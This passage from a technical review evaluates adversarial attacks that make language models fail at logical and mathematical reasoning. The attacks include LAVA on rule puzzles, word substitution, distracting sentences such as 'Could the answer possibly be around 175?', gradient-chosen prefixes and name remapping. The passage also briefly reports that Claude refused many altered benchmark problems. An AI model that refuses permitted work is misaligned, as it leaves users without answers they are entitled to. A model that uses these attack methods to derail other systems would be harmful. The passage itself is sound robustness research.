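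Part of the variation comes from the number of sentences the proof uses. LAVA succeeded on 19.3 percent of puzzles with one-sentence proofs, 30.0 percent of those with two, and 47.4 percent of those with three or more. It never succeeded on the fifth of puzzles whose proofs use no sentences. In those puzzles, no fact or rule has the query as its conclusion, and LAVA cannot add one, so its failure is weak evidence that the network is exact on them. On the remaining four fifths, it succeeded about 36 percent of the time.

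Most of the failing examples also caused other networks to fail. A medium-sized RoBERTa failed on 84.4 percent of those found with the large version, and a small one failed on 82.1 percent. The second figure is weaker evidence, because the small network got about a quarter of ordinary questions wrong anyway. The large network failed on 80.2 percent of the examples found with the medium-sized one, which is stronger evidence. Examples from HotFlip and TextFooler transferred less often, at 55.1 and 64.6 percent. Gaskell and colleagues conclude that LAVA finds weaknesses that the networks share. However, all three networks are versions of RoBERTa trained on the same puzzles, so the result does not show that a different type of network would have these weaknesses.

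### What the network got wrong

One of the successful attacks started from a puzzle with seven facts, including "Dave is big", and the query "Dave is not big". The attacker negated the query to make it "Dave is big", deleted three facts and turned three others into rules. In the new puzzle, Dave is big if Fiona is round and Charlie is furry. The puzzle's other rules also imply that Dave is big if he is smart. He is smart if Fiona is blue and Charlie is furry. Both derivations require Charlie to be furry, and the attacker had deleted that fact. The correct answer is therefore false, but the network answered true.

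"Dave is big" also appears in this puzzle as a condition of another rule, "If Fiona is round and Dave is big then Erin is big". Gaskell and colleagues read through the successful attacks and found that the network often failed when the query appeared as a condition like this. The rule only establishes what would follow if Dave were big, so a network that applied the rules would not treat the condition as evidence that he is.

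The network also often kept answering "true" after the attacker deleted a fact at the start of a long proof, even though the proof no longer worked. Clark and colleagues' networks had sometimes made the same mistake. Gaskell and colleagues suggest that the network works backwards from the query but stops before checking the whole proof.

Gaskell and colleagues also noticed errors with rules about "someone". The network had trouble distinguishing "if someone is happy then they like John" from "if someone is happy then Anne likes John". LAVA cannot generate such rules, so it could not exploit this weakness, and an attacker with more kinds of edit might have succeeded more often. These patterns come from reading examples rather than a controlled test, so the explanations are tentative. The researchers think that shortcuts play only a minor part, because otherwise the network would fail more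 often.

They limited the number of edits because an attacker that could change most of a puzzle easily made the network fail. They worried that it might be failing because the puzzles were unfamiliar and not because it reasoned poorly. The cause matters for explaining a failure, but a test of exactness does not need the limit, because a heavily edited puzzle is still a valid input.

### Two ways of generating the same puzzles

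Researchers can also expose a wrong rule without an attacker, by training a network on puzzles from one generator and testing it on puzzles from another. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2022), in *On the Paradox of Learning to Reason from Data*, did this with BERT, a language model from 2018. Their puzzles are simpler than the RuleTakers ones, because every statement is about one person, Alice, and no rule contains "not". Each puzzle uses 5 to 30 adjectives and up to 120 rules, and answering it takes at most six steps.

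They first proved that BERT is large enough for the task by setting its weights by hand, so that the first layer reads the puzzle and each later layer carries out one step of the deduction. This version solved every puzzle of up to ten steps, so when a trained BERT fails on a six-step puzzle, the cause is not a lack of capacity.

Two methods generated the puzzles. The rules-first method draws facts and rules at random and works out which statements are true. The answers-first method decides at random which statements are true and then draws facts and rules that agree with those choices. Both methods can produce every possible puzzle, but with different probabilities. Drawing uniformly from all possible puzzles would have been no better, because over 99.99 percent of them have 30 adjectives and 120 rules.

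BERT trained on 560,000 puzzles from each method, less those set aside for testing. The table shows its accuracy in percent by the number of steps required, including a later network trained on both methods:

| Training puzzles | Test puzzles | 0 steps | 2 steps | 4 steps | 6 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rules first | Rules first | 99.9 | 99.7 | 98.3 | 95.5 |
| Rules first | Answers first | 99.8 | 99.3 | 90.4 | 57.3 |
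| Answers first | Answers first | 100.0 | 99.9 | 99.7 | 99.0 |
| Answers first | Rules first | 97.3 | 53.0 | 59.5 | 69.2 |
| Both | Both | 99.9 | 99.8 | 98.8 | 95.6 |
| Both | Answers first, with more alternative proofs | 98.1 | 92.5 | 65.8 | 55.2 |

A model trained on both methods did little better than guessing on six-step puzzles when Zhang and colleagues changed the answers-first generator slightly, so that true statements tended to have more alternative proofs. Before this test, training on both methods had looked like a solution.

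Zhang and colleagues propose that BERT relied partly on statistics that help to predict the answer. The simplest is the number of rules. Adding a rule can make new statements provable but never makes a provable one unprovable, so puzzles with more rules tend to have more true answers. In the rules-first data, about half of the queries were true in puzzles with 38 rules, and 92.7 percent in puzzles with 80. To test this, they built a training set in which the number of rules, up to 80, did not help to predict the answer. Training on it raised BERT's accuracy on six-step answers-first puzzles from 57.3 to 68.1 percent.

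Removing every such statistic is impractical. Among rules-first puzzles with 15 facts, 90.8 percent of queries are true. This share can rise to 97.5 percent when the average rule length is also fixed, and to 99.1 percent when the number of rules is fixed too. To balance true and false answers in that last group, a developer would have to generate at least 55 times as many puzzles as they keep.

This experiment needs only the target model's answers, and it shows that the network fails on a large share of ordinary puzzles, not just on ones chosen to make it fail. But someone has to think of a second generator that exposes the fault. The network trained on both methods would have passed if Zhang and colleagues had tested it only on puzzles from those two. LAVA instead learned from the target model which edits to make, although people had chosen the kinds of edit.

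A third approach is to test networks on a fixed set of edited puzzles. For *RobustLR*, Sanyal, Liao and Ren (2022) added a condition to a rule, negated its conclusion or rewrote the rule in an equivalent form. Networks that were almost perfect on ordinary test puzzles were inconsistent on these, especially when the edits involved negation. One rewrite turns "if Charlie is tall then Erin is kind" into "if Erin is not kind then Charlie is not tall". The two are equivalent in ordinary logic, and *RobustLR* allows the answer "unknown". Under the closed-world convention of RuleTakers, the same rewrite could change the answer, because a solver could no longer use the rule to prove that Erin is kind. A rewrite that preserves the answer under one convention can therefore produce false failures under another.

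### Networks that write out their steps

The networks described so far had to answer immediately. In 2025, György and colleagues repeated the two-generator experiment with a ten-layer transformer that learned to write out its reasoning. The transformer starts with a list of the known facts, copies a rule whose conditions are all on the list, and adds the rule's conclusion. It repeats this until it reaches the query or no rule yields anything new. This method, called *forward chaining*, always gives the correct answer for puzzles of this type if every step is correct.

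After training only on rules-first puzzles, the network had an accuracy of 1.0 on new rules-first puzzles and 0.999 on answers-first ones, much better than a version trained to answer directly. György and colleagues attribute the improvement to the change of task. The number of rules may help a network guess the final answer, but it is little help in deciding which fact to write next.

The result is not directly comparable with Zhang and colleagues' figures, because these puzzles had at most 20 adjectives and 40 rules. The comparison with the direct-answer version is more reliable, since both versions learned from the same kind of puzzles.

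*To See the Unseen* (Lazić, Fowl and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up from the same research group, tested such networks on puzzles with symbols that had never appeared in training. The names of the symbols make no difference to the logic. The networks did well with familiar symbols, but the standard transformer failed with new ones, either leaving them out of its reasoning or replacing them with familiar ones.

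One reason is that the network had learned never to write the unused symbols. Another is that training makes them hard to tell apart. A network represents each symbol by a list of numbers, and Lazić and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, each training step multiplies the distance between the lists for two unused symbols by at most

1 − η(λ − r²p)

Here η is the size of the training step, λ is the strength of a standard penalty on large weights, r limits the size of the network's internal signal, and p is the highest probability the network gives to either symbol on the training data. Once the network fits its data well, p is close to 0, so the factor is below 1 and the two lists become almost identical.

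The researchers largely solved the problem by making it easier for the network to copy symbols, training it on many different symbols, and either freezing the lists or resetting them regularly. A developer might reasonably say that symbols the network has never seen are outside its task. But if they count as valid inputs, the original high scores did not reflect a class of failures.

### What the last 0.001 means

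György and colleagues tested 2,048 random puzzles from each generator. If they rounded to three decimal places, a score of 0.999 means two or three wrong answers, and 1.0 means none or one. The difference between the two scores could easily be due to chance. Even a network that fails on one puzzle in 680 would have about a 5 percent chance of answering all 2,048 correctly.

The two or three errors are enough to show that the network is not exact. It always output the most probable next word, so the errors did not come from random sampling and should recur if the test is repeated.

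György and colleagues do not analyse these errors. Two very different faults could explain them, and both fit a score of 0.999 on random puzzles. One is that every written step has an independent 1 in 10,000 chance of being wrong, like the carrying mistakes in long sums. A ten-step solution would then be correct 99.9 percent of the time, but a 10,000-step solution only about 37 percent of the time. The other is that the network applies the rules correctly except in one rare arrangement of facts and rules, where it always fails. Longer puzzles might then be no problem, but an attacker that found the arrangement could make the network fail almost every time.

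Some networks that reason in steps have made no errors in testing. *Outcome-Based RL Provably Leads Transformers to Reason* (2026) describes a small transformer that learned to follow chains of links. Its training examples needed at most four steps, but it solved every test example, including ones that needed up to eleven, by using the correct method of following the chain one link at a time. This is better evidence than a high score on examples like those in training, but the test examples were again random.

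Searching for failures could help separate the two explanations of György and colleagues' errors, but neither they nor Lazić and colleagues ran such a search. The nearest work seems to be *Logicbreaks* (2024), which studies attacks on models that predict the successive states of a proof, mainly to make them ignore given rules. LAVA's method would need little change to search for these errors. The solver could check every written step as well as the final answer, and the attacker could be rewarded whenever the target model gave more probability to a wrong step. The search would also catch correct answers reached by faulty reasoning, which a true-or-false test counts as successes.

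There is recent evidence that written reasoning lets general language models solve a wider range of problems without making them exact. Jiang and Zhai (2026), in *Competence-Based Evaluation of Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, gave OpenAI's GPT-5.4 lists of statements such as "Amy is in front of Bob" and asked about the two people at the ends of the line. They also reworded the statements, for example as "Bob is behind Amy", and shuffled them. For lines of up to 1,024 people, GPT-5.4 without written reasoning got 77.1 percent of the original versions and 82.6 percent of the reworded ones right. At its high reasoning setting, it got 99.9 and 99.4 percent right.

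With 2,048 people, the high setting scored 94 percent on the original versions and 65 percent on the reworded ones, compared with 50 percent for guessing. The longer test also changed how the statements were presented, so length alone may not explain the drop. Jiang and Zhai used no attacker in either test.

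## Attacks on general language models that change the wording of a problem

An exact model would answer a problem correctly however it was worded. Jiang and Zhai reworded their problems by fixed rules. Other researchers let an algorithm search for a wording that makes the model fail, by replacing words, adding irrelevant text or renaming things, with the aim of keeping the correct answer the same. Attacks that change the numbers need a new reference answer. *Testing LLM Arithmetic Reasoning Generalization with Automatic Numeric-Remapping Attacks* (2026) also distinguishes between these two kinds of attack.

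These searches have produced many wrong answers, but some are weak evidence about the model's reasoning. The new wording may have changed the problem, or the model may have made a mistake it would sometimes make on the original.

### Replacing one word at a time

*MSCR* (2025) describes an attack on two sets of mathematics problems, the school word problems of GSM8K and the 500 harder problems of MATH500. The target models were twelve open models from 2024 and 2025. The attack goes through a question word by word:

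1. It collects possible replacements for the word from three sources: words that the target model represents by similar lists of numbers, synonyms in the dictionary WordNet, and words that BERT predicts in the same place.
2. It puts one replacement into the question and has the target model solve it.
3. If the answer differs from the reference answer, the attack stops, and a second language model checks whether the answer to the changed question is really wrong.
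4. Otherwise the attack tries the next replacement, then the next word, until it succeeds or runs out.

The attacker needs the target model's table of word representations for the first source, and only its answers for everything else. The table gives the percentage of correct answers for four of the twelve models:

| Target model | GSM8K before | GSM8K after | MATH500 before | MATH500 after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
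| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 94.4 | 75.6 | 93.0 | 79.2 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 98.1 | 77.8 | 92.0 | 75.0 |
| Llama 3 70B | 93.9 | 65.4 | 57.6 | 45.0 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 85.9 | 36.0 | 76.2 | 49.8 |

The "before" and "after" figures are not comparable. Before the attack, a model had one try at each question in each run. Under attack, it failed a question if any one of the replacements led to a wrong answer. The models also sampled their answers, so repetition alone would produce some errors. Suppose a model gets a question wrong on one try in 500, however it is worded, and the attacker has 100 replacements to try. The chance of at least one wrong answer is

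1 − 0.998¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.18

which is almost the whole drop for the DeepSeek model on GSM8K. A fair baseline would put the unchanged question to the model equally often, and *MSCR* has none.

Some of the published examples look like slips of this kind. In one, the only change was to start the question with a lowercase "t". The DeepSeek model correctly listed the proper divisors of 220 but added them up to 220 instead of 284.

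### One problem changed in two ways

In one GSM8K problem, Josh buys a house for $80,000 and spends $50,000 on repairs, which increase the house's value by 150 percent. The question is how much profit he makes. The increase is 150 percent of $80,000, or $120,000, so the house is worth $200,000. Josh has spent $130,000, so his profit is $70,000.

The attack on Gemma 2 27B replaced "Josh" with "he". A careful reader would still answer $70,000, but the model converted 150 percent to 0.150 instead of 1.5, calculated an increase of $12,000 and concluded that Josh had lost $38,000. This is a genuine failure, although the new word may not have caused it.

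The attack on Gemma 3 27B changed "by 150%" to "to 150%", which changes the answer a careful reader would give. If the value rises to 150 percent of the purchase price, the house is worth $120,000 and Josh loses $10,000. The model took 150 percent of the full $130,000 and answered $65,000. That is wrong on the most natural reading, but the new problem is different and less clear, so comparing this failure with the model's success on the original is no longer fair. *MSCR* relies on automatic filters and the second language model to catch such cases, and describes no human check.

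To test transfer, the researchers gave o3, an OpenAI reasoning model from 2025, the questions they had altered to make Gemma 3 27B fail. Its accuracy fell from 97.4 to 81.5 percent on GSM8K and from 98.2 to 91.4 percent on MATH500. If the other questions were left unchanged, nearly four fifths of the GSM8K changes that made Gemma fail also made o3 fail. Random errors by Gemma would not carry over to another model this often. The two models may share a weakness, but o3 is much stronger, so many of the changes probably altered the problem itself.

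Automatic rewording has introduced errors into other tests too. *FormInv* (2026) audited 129 problems that a language model had paraphrased for an earlier test. It flagged four paraphrases because all four models under test solved the original and at least three failed the new version. Manual reading and the proof checker Lean found four more, which the automatic method had missed because the models kept giving the original answer. GPT-4o's score was inflated because it gave the original answer to three of the faulty paraphrases.

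### Adding an irrelevant sentence

An attacker can reduce this risk by leaving the question alone and adding text before or after it. *Universal Adversarial Triggers for Attacking and Analyzing NLP* (2019) used gradients to find short texts that caused errors on many inputs, some of which also worked on models of other designs. In *Cats Confuse Reasoning LLM* (2025), Rajeev, Ramamurthy and colleagues searched for such texts using only a model's answers.

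The main target was DeepSeek R1, which is expensive to query repeatedly because it writes long chains of reasoning. The search therefore used DeepSeek V3, a cheaper model from the same company. GPT-4o proposed an addition to a problem, received V3's answer and revised the addition up to 20 times. The additions led V3 to answer incorrectly on 574 of the 1,618 problems it had previously solved, or 35 percent. R1 also answered about 114 of the altered problems incorrectly.

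The researchers then read and solved these problems themselves. Only 60 percent still had their original meaning, even though GPT-4o had been told not to change the question. R1 was wrong on about 80 percent of those, so roughly 55 of the 114 were real failures.

From the successful attacks, they picked three sentences that seemed likely to work on any problem:

- a reminder to save at least 20 percent of one's earnings
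- the remark that cats sleep for most of their lives
- the question "Could the answer possibly be around 175?"

They added these to 225 problems and reported that R1's error rate tripled, from 1.5 to 4.5 percent. But the higher figure counts a problem as a failure if any of the three sentences led to a wrong answer, while the lower one appears to be the rate for a single attempt. Three attempts at the unchanged problem, each with an independent 1.5 percent chance of error, would fail at least once with probability

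1 − 0.985³ ≈ 0.044

so repetition alone could account for the tripling. The same is true of a smaller model trained on R1's answers. Its reported rate was 8 percent, and three attempts at its normal error rate of 2.8 percent would give about 8.2. Repetition would probably produce somewhat less than this in practice, because a model tends to fail the same hard problems each time.

Individually, the sentences multiplied R1's error rate by 1.7, 1.0 and 2.0. According to the abstract, the remark about cats more than doubles the chance of an error, yet it seems to be the sentence that had no effect on R1. With 225 problems, an error rate of 1.5 percent means three or four wrong answers per run, so even a doubling is weak evidence of an effect.

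One of R1's answers is more convincing than the totals, because the question about 175 clearly affected it. R1 correctly answered 61 to a geometry problem about the length of one side of a triangle. When the question was added, R1 misapplied a theorem and found no length that fitted. It then wrote that the problem suggested an answer of around 175, and gave 175. The added question changes nothing about the triangle, so a careful reader would still answer 61.

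### Choosing a prefix with gradients

Some recent models reason by passing a small number of internal states, often around ten, from one step to the next, and write only the answer. In *Assessing Adversarial Robustness of Latent Reasoning Models*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) attacked five small models of this type, with 124 million to about 2 billion parameters, and two small models that reason in text. They used 100 to 300 problems from each of three sets of school mathematics problems.

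The attack puts three or five tokens in front of the question and leaves the question itself unchanged. It tries to maximise

P(chosen wrong answer | prefix, question) − P(correct answer | prefix, question)

The gradients indicate which tokens are likely to raise this difference. In each of 30 rounds, the attacker tests 40 candidate prefixes. The table shows the percentage of GSM8K problems that some of the models solved:

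| Target model | Reasons in | No prefix | Five-token prefix |
|---|---|---|---|
| CODI | Internal states | 56.0 | 3.9 |
| CoLaR | Internal states | 27.3 | 0.2 |
| RoT | Internal states | 24.3 | 4.2 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | Text | 40.7 | 25.3 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | Text | 77.3 | 61.4 |

Random tokens also lowered accuracy, but generally by less than the chosen ones. Part of the gap between the two types of model may come from the attack. Gradients pass easily through internal states but not through a choice of words, so the search may have been weaker against models that reason in text.

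In a second test, which used no gradients, the researchers put a true but irrelevant statement, such as "A week has 7 days", before each question. They repeated this with 30 statements. On average, CoLaR still solved 32 percent of the GSM8K problems it had solved without an added statement, while the DeepSeek model that CoLaR was built from still solved 86 percent. This supports the view that reasoning in text makes a model harder to mislead.

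A few odd tokens in front of a question could change its meaning, especially if they include numbers. Chen and colleagues had another language model judge whether each prefix could change the answer. The judge flagged at most about 2 percent of the three-token prefixes for any model and problem set, and none of the five-token ones. When they repeated the search on CODI with numbers forbidden, three-token prefixes lowered its accuracy from 56 to 26 percent, compared with 7.8 percent when numbers were allowed.

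These checks show that a change of meaning is unlikely, but they don't show whether a question that starts with meaningless tokens is a valid input. A tester could reasonably accept only ordinary English. The 30 true statements meet that standard, so they are better evidence against exactness than the prefixes, even though the prefixes do more damage.

### Renaming the parts of a planning problem

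In a planning problem, the text states what each action requires and what it changes. The names are arbitrary, and a conventional planner finds the same plan whatever names are used. Obadinma and Zhu's attack changes these names, and they checked every renamed problem with a solver before using it. Of the attacks described here, this one gives the best guarantee that the problem stayed the same.

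Obadinma and Zhu's attacker was a version of Llama 3.2 with 3 billion parameters. They first trained it on 500 sets of names that had often caused failures, then rewarded it whenever DeepSeek-V3.2 failed to produce a correct plan, with a bonus for names far in meaning from the originals. They sometimes used a third model to describe which names had caused confusion in V3.2's failed reasoning. They then tested the names on other models.

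They used two random or untrained baselines. One replaced each name with a random English word, and the other took names from the attacker before its training. In the "Unlock" task, the model must fetch a key and open a door, and in "Blocks World" it must stack blocks in a given arrangement. The table shows the percentage of correct plans when each model had one attempt:

| Target model and task | Original names | Random words | Untrained attacker | Trained attacker |
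|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1, Unlock | 83 | 73 | 63 | 14 |
| o4-mini, Unlock | 93 | 57 | 70 | 16 |
| DeepSeek R1, Blocks World | 89 | 56 | 55 | 33 |
| o4-mini, Blocks World | 92 | 44 | 72 | 40 |
| gpt-oss-120b, Blocks World | 93 | 21 | 41 | 12 |

The search made a large difference on Unlock. On Blocks World, random words caused most of the drop in success rate, and for o4-mini the trained attacker lowered it by only four more points. Feedback after every action helped the models on the grid tasks. With this feedback, R1 solved 53 percent of the Unlock problems that used the attacker's names, but 99 percent of those that used the original names.

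### Reading errors and reasoning errors

A model makes a *reading error* when it solves a different problem from the one in the text, and a *reasoning error* when it reads the problem correctly but takes a wrong step. Either error on a valid input refutes exactness, but the distinction helps explain the failure, because a model that misreads a sentence may still calculate perfectly.

The type of change does not determine the type of error. In one *MSCR* example, a glass costs $5, every second glass costs 60 percent of that, and Kylar wants 16. The right total is 8 × 5 + 8 × 3 = 64 dollars. After the attack added an underscore before the word "to", the larger DeepSeek model made no arithmetic mistake, but it applied the discount to every glass after the first and answered 5 + 15 × 3 = 50.

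In another example, the attack changed "less than" to "less Ethan" in a question about the greatest integer less than (√7 + √5)⁶. The question is no longer proper English, and a strict tester would exclude it. Qwen2.5-Math-7B still read the phrase as "less than" and correctly expanded the expression to 6768 + 1144√35. It also found that 1144√35 is just under 6768, which makes the total just under 13,536 and the correct answer 13,535, but it answered 6,768.

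To find the source of the errors, Chen and colleagues gave a model the original question together with the internal states it had produced for the attacked question, and then did the reverse. With the states from the attacked questions, CoLaR's accuracy on original questions fell from 27.3 to 1.0 percent. With the states from the original questions, its accuracy on attacked questions rose from 0 to 25.3 percent. The attack therefore lowered CoLaR's accuracy almost entirely by changing its internal states. For RoT, each exchange changed accuracy by less than one percentage point, so the prefix must have affected its answers in some other way. Qwen3-0.6B, which reasons in text, improved from 32.3 to 70.3 percent on attacked questions when it was given the reasoning it had written for the originals.

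This shows where the error is, but misreading the problem would also damage the later reasoning. For one question, the researchers translated CODI's internal states back into words and found that a prefix containing numbers had filled them with unrelated numbers. The model may have taken these numbers to be part of the problem.

Obadinma and Zhu tried to separate understanding from planning. They asked the models to replace each strange name with an ordinary one that fitted its role, then plan with the new names. On a simple task of walking to an object, o4-mini's success rate rose from 60 to 98 percent. On Blocks World, o4-mini's rate rose from 40 to 64 percent and R1's from 33 to 55 percent. They conclude that the models understand the renamed problems but fail to plan in them.

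That conclusion fits the walking task better than Blocks World, where an automatic judge found that the models had recovered the meaning of only about half the names. Both models also succeeded far less often than they did with the original names. Still, an exact planner would not need to guess what the names mean, because the text defines every action. In one failed attempt on Blocks World, R1 correctly wrote that the first action in its plan was impossible because a required fact was missing, but gave the plan anyway.

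### Results on newer models

Language models have quickly become more robust to renaming. *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners* (2025) tested models on planning problems from a 2023 competition, with the usual names and with every name replaced. GPT-4.1 solved 20 problems with the usual names and none with the replacements, while GPT-5 solved 205 and 152. Gemini 3.1 Pro did only modestly worse on the renamed problems, but it used substantially more reasoning on them. It often recognised a familiar puzzle, such as the box-pushing game Sokoban, from its structure alone. This recognition helps it solve the problem, but may help less on an unfamiliar puzzle.

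*Magenta* (2026) paraphrased the 30 problems of the 2026 AIME, an American school mathematics competition, and checked each paraphrase before use. The accuracy of K2-Horizon-375B fell from 90 to 86.7 percent, a difference of one problem, and that of a 7-billion-parameter version fell from 80 to 70 percent, a difference of three. When they worked with Lean, both models solved all the original and paraphrased problems. *Robust Reasoning Benchmark* (2026) likewise found leading models largely resistant to 13 fixed changes to the text, except that Claude refused to answer many of the altered problems.

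None of these tests searched for the wording that would most hurt a particular model's performance. More training data helped Balogh and Jelasity's chess models much less against a search than against random moves, and the same could be true here. Nobody seems to have run any of the four searches above against the leading models of 2026.

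## Attacks on general language models that create new problems

An attacker that changes the numbers or writes a new problem can reach many more of the valid inputs than one that only rewords existing problems, but it must also supply a new reference answer. The methods below differ in how they produce that answer and in how closely they adapt to the target model's mistakes, though some barely adapt.

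### Changing the numbers in a word problem

In *Testing LLM Arithmetic Reasoning Generalization with Automatic Numeric-Remapping Attacks*, Malia Barker and colleagues changed the numbers in school arithmetic problems but kept the calculation the same. They used small numbers, because models were already known to make more errors on large ones. GPT-OSS 120B, an open OpenAI model, did the writing, and ordinary code checked each stage:

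1. The model writes the solution as a formula with named quantities. The code puts in the original numbers and rejects the formula unless it gives the original answer.
2. The model lists which quantities may change and on what conditions, such as staying whole or positive.
3. The model picks new numbers, and the code checks them against those conditions.
4. The code evaluates the formula with the new numbers to get the new reference answer.
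5. The model lists the exact phrases to replace, and the code replaces them without touching the rest of the text.
6. A final audit by the code discards problems in which an old number remains, a new one is missing or the wording looks malformed.

In one problem, Natalia sells clips to 48 friends in April and half as many clips in May, and the question is how many she sells altogether. The formula is

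a + a / d

With a = 48 and d = 2, the answer is 72. The new values a = 30 and d = 5 give 36. In the problem's text, "48" becomes "30" and "half as many" becomes "a fifth as many". If the model instead replaced "half as many" with "5", Natalia would sell 5 clips in May and the answer would be 35, not 36.

The check in step 1 can let a wrong formula through. For a problem about 2 boxes of 2 pens, adding and multiplying both give 4, but for 3 boxes of 5 pens they give 8 and 15. An unclear original problem also produces an unclear new one. In one altered problem, Mrs. Hilt's desk is 25 feet from a water fountain, and the question is how far she walks on five trips to the fountain. The reference answer is 125 feet, which leaves out the walk back. Barker and colleagues relied mainly on automatic checks and call for more systematic audits by people.

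They started from problems that GPT-OSS had solved. The pipeline produced acceptable new versions of 732 of the 1,885 problems from GSM8K, 1,597 of 1,700 from MAWPS and 570 of 593 from MultiArith. Problems in the last two sets are generally shorter and more uniform. The table shows the percentage of correct answers, with the reported drop in percentage points:

| Problem set | Target model | All originals | Altered problems | Reported drop |
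|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | Gemma 4 31B | 81.35 | 74.18 | 25.82 |
| GSM8K | DeepSeek-R1 70B | 82.95 | 80.60 | 19.40 |
| GSM8K | GPT-OSS 120B | 94.25 | 87.84 | 12.16 |
| MAWPS | Gemma 4 31B | 94.47 | 98.25 | 1.75 |
| MAWPS | DeepSeek-R1 70B | 88.43 | 96.62 | 3.38 |
| MAWPS | GPT-OSS 120B | 95.94 | 98.81 | 1.19 |
| MultiArith | Gemma 4 31B | 97.83 | 98.42 | 1.58 |
| MultiArith | DeepSeek-R1 70B | 95.67 | 98.25 | 1.75 |
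| MultiArith | GPT-OSS 120B | 98.83 | 100.00 | 0.00 |

This attack hardly adapts to the target model. GPT-OSS's answers determine which problems are included, but no model's answers affect the choice of new numbers, and all three models get the same altered problems. Each original has only one new version, so the failure rates are closer to a random baseline than to an attack success rate. An attacker with the formula could generate thousands of versions of Natalia's problem with known answers and keep those that the model gets wrong, but Barker and colleagues did not try this.

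### How much of the drop comes from selection

The reported drops are measured from 100 percent, because GPT-OSS had solved every original problem that went into the pipeline. But a model that solves a problem once may not solve it again. Suppose a model always solves 1,600 of 2,000 problems and has an even chance of solving each of the other 400. On its first run, it solves about 1,800. If a tester then gives it those 1,800 again, unchanged, it solves the 1,600 and about 100 of the other 200, or 94.4 percent. Its score has fallen by 5.6 points although neither the problems nor the model changed.

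In general, if p is the model's chance of solving a given problem, its expected score on the second run is

(sum of p²) / (sum of p)

with both sums taken over the full set of problems. This is never lower than the model's average score on the full set. GPT-OSS solved 94.25 percent of the GSM8K originals, so selection should account for at most about 5.75 of its 12.16 points, provided that the 732 retained problems are no harder than the rest. The remaining 6.4 points may come from real trouble with the new numbers, from faults in the altered problems, or from answers that the scoring program could not read.

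The other two models had not solved all the originals. Gemma 4 solved 1,627 of the 2,000 GSM8K problems, so it solved at most 1,627 of the 1,885 that GPT-OSS got right, or 86.3 percent. It solved at least 1,512 of the 1,885, or 80.2 percent, even if it also solved all 115 problems that GPT-OSS missed. If the retained problems are typical, the new numbers therefore lowered Gemma's score by 6 to 12 points, not 25.82. The same calculation for DeepSeek-R1 gives 1.3 to 7.4 points instead of 19.40. The retained problems may be simpler than average, because long and varied problems are harder to convert. If so, the models' original scores on them were probably higher and the true drops larger.

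On MAWPS and MultiArith, all three models did better on the altered problems than on the full set of originals. DeepSeek-R1 scored 88.43 percent on the original MAWPS problems and 96.62 percent on the altered ones, even though the paper reports a drop of 3.38 points. The selection of problems to alter had presumably removed many hard or badly written ones. The results on these two sets give little evidence that changing the numbers makes the problems harder for the models.

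To separate the two effects, a tester would rerun each model on the same 732 original problems with the same settings and compare its scores with those on the altered versions. Barker and colleagues do not report the models' accuracy on those originals. People would also need to read a sample of the failures, because rerunning the originals cannot reveal faults in the altered problems.

### Rewriting a problem until the model fails

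Hou, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Automated Robustness Evaluation of Mathematical Reasoning*, ran a control of this kind for their method, first called AR-Checker and later MASTER. The method keeps the original answer but can restructure the whole text and add new facts, and it adapts to each target model.

One language model, the rewriter, proposes a new version of a problem, and the target model answers it. Another model, the verifier, judges whether the meaning is unchanged and whether the target's answer is wrong. If the attempt fails, the rewriter receives the result and proposes another version. The attack runs five such conversations in parallel, each with up to three rounds, and stops at the first success, so it tries at most 15 versions per problem.

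Hou and colleagues used problems that each target model had solved. On GSM8K, the attack succeeded on 61.67 percent of problems against an 8-billion-parameter DeepSeek model and 94 percent against the much smaller Llama 3.2 1B. When the models were given the unchanged problems as many times as in the attack, they failed at least once on 39.33 and 68 percent, respectively. Repetition alone could explain almost two thirds of the success rate against the DeepSeek model. This comparison is rough because the attack figures match those from runs in which the models always chose the most probable next token, while the repeated runs used random sampling.

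The researchers then gave each failing example to the same model five more times. On GSM8K, the DeepSeek model answered 54.4 percent of these retries correctly and the Llama model 47.1 percent. Most of these failures were not consistent, but the questions were unusually hard. The DeepSeek model had failed at least once in 12 tries on 39 percent of the originals. If its chance of error were the same on every original, that would mean an error rate of about 4 percent per try, compared with 45.6 percent on the failing examples. Some of this difference probably comes from originals the model was already unsure about.

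One failing example adds a $10 vase to the problem about Kylar's 16 glasses, with an instruction to ignore the vase's cost. The correct total is still $64. Llama 3 8B calculated $64 but then added the vase's $10 to get $74. The DeepSeek model priced each glass at 60 percent of the one before and got about $12.50, while Gemma 2 2B left out the discount and got $80. The new problem is clear, so ambiguous wording does not explain these failures.

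The success rate depends heavily on how many versions of each problem the attack tries. With 50 versions per problem, it rose from 64 to 88 percent against Llama 3 8B. How often failing examples transfer between models depends on how strong the models are. Llama 3.2 1B also failed on 73 percent of the examples found with the DeepSeek model, while the DeepSeek model failed on about 18 percent of those found with Llama 3.2 1B. But Llama 3.2 1B solves only 45 percent of ordinary GSM8K problems, so the 73 percent figure partly reflects its general weakness.

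Hou and colleagues also attacked larger models on the 30 problems of the 2025 AIME competition, with GPT-5 as both rewriter and verifier. Qwen3-235B-Thinking's accuracy fell from 87 to 67 percent, or six problems. They did not rerun the unchanged problems for this test, so it is unclear how many of the six additional failures the search caused.

### Writing problems from a hypothesis about the model's weakness

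In *Automatically Generating Hard Math Problems from Hypothesis-Driven Error Analysis*, Fu, Heddaya and Tan (2026) started from problems that their target model, Llama 3.3 70B (2024), had failed. They gave it each problem in the MATH test set five times and kept only those it got wrong every time. A problem that the model had a 30 percent chance of getting wrong on each try would pass this filter only about once in 400 times. The remaining problems should therefore reflect lasting weaknesses more than occasional slips.

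A program called Hypogenic then used another language model to propose which mathematical topics the target model tends to fail on. It scored each hypothesis by how often the hypothesis matched the recorded right and wrong answers. The researchers repeated this with five ways of dividing mathematics into topics and took the two most accurate hypotheses from each. Llama 3.3 wrote new problems on the hypothesized topics, and after removing flawed ones, the researchers tested Llama on 20 problems per hypothesis.

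Llama solved only 45 percent of the problems on modular arithmetic, divisibility and the properties of integers, compared with 77 percent of the original MATH set. But it solved 95 percent of the problems generated from three of the ten hypotheses. Over all ten sets, it solved 78.5 percent, slightly more than on MATH, so most of the hypotheses did not produce harder problems.

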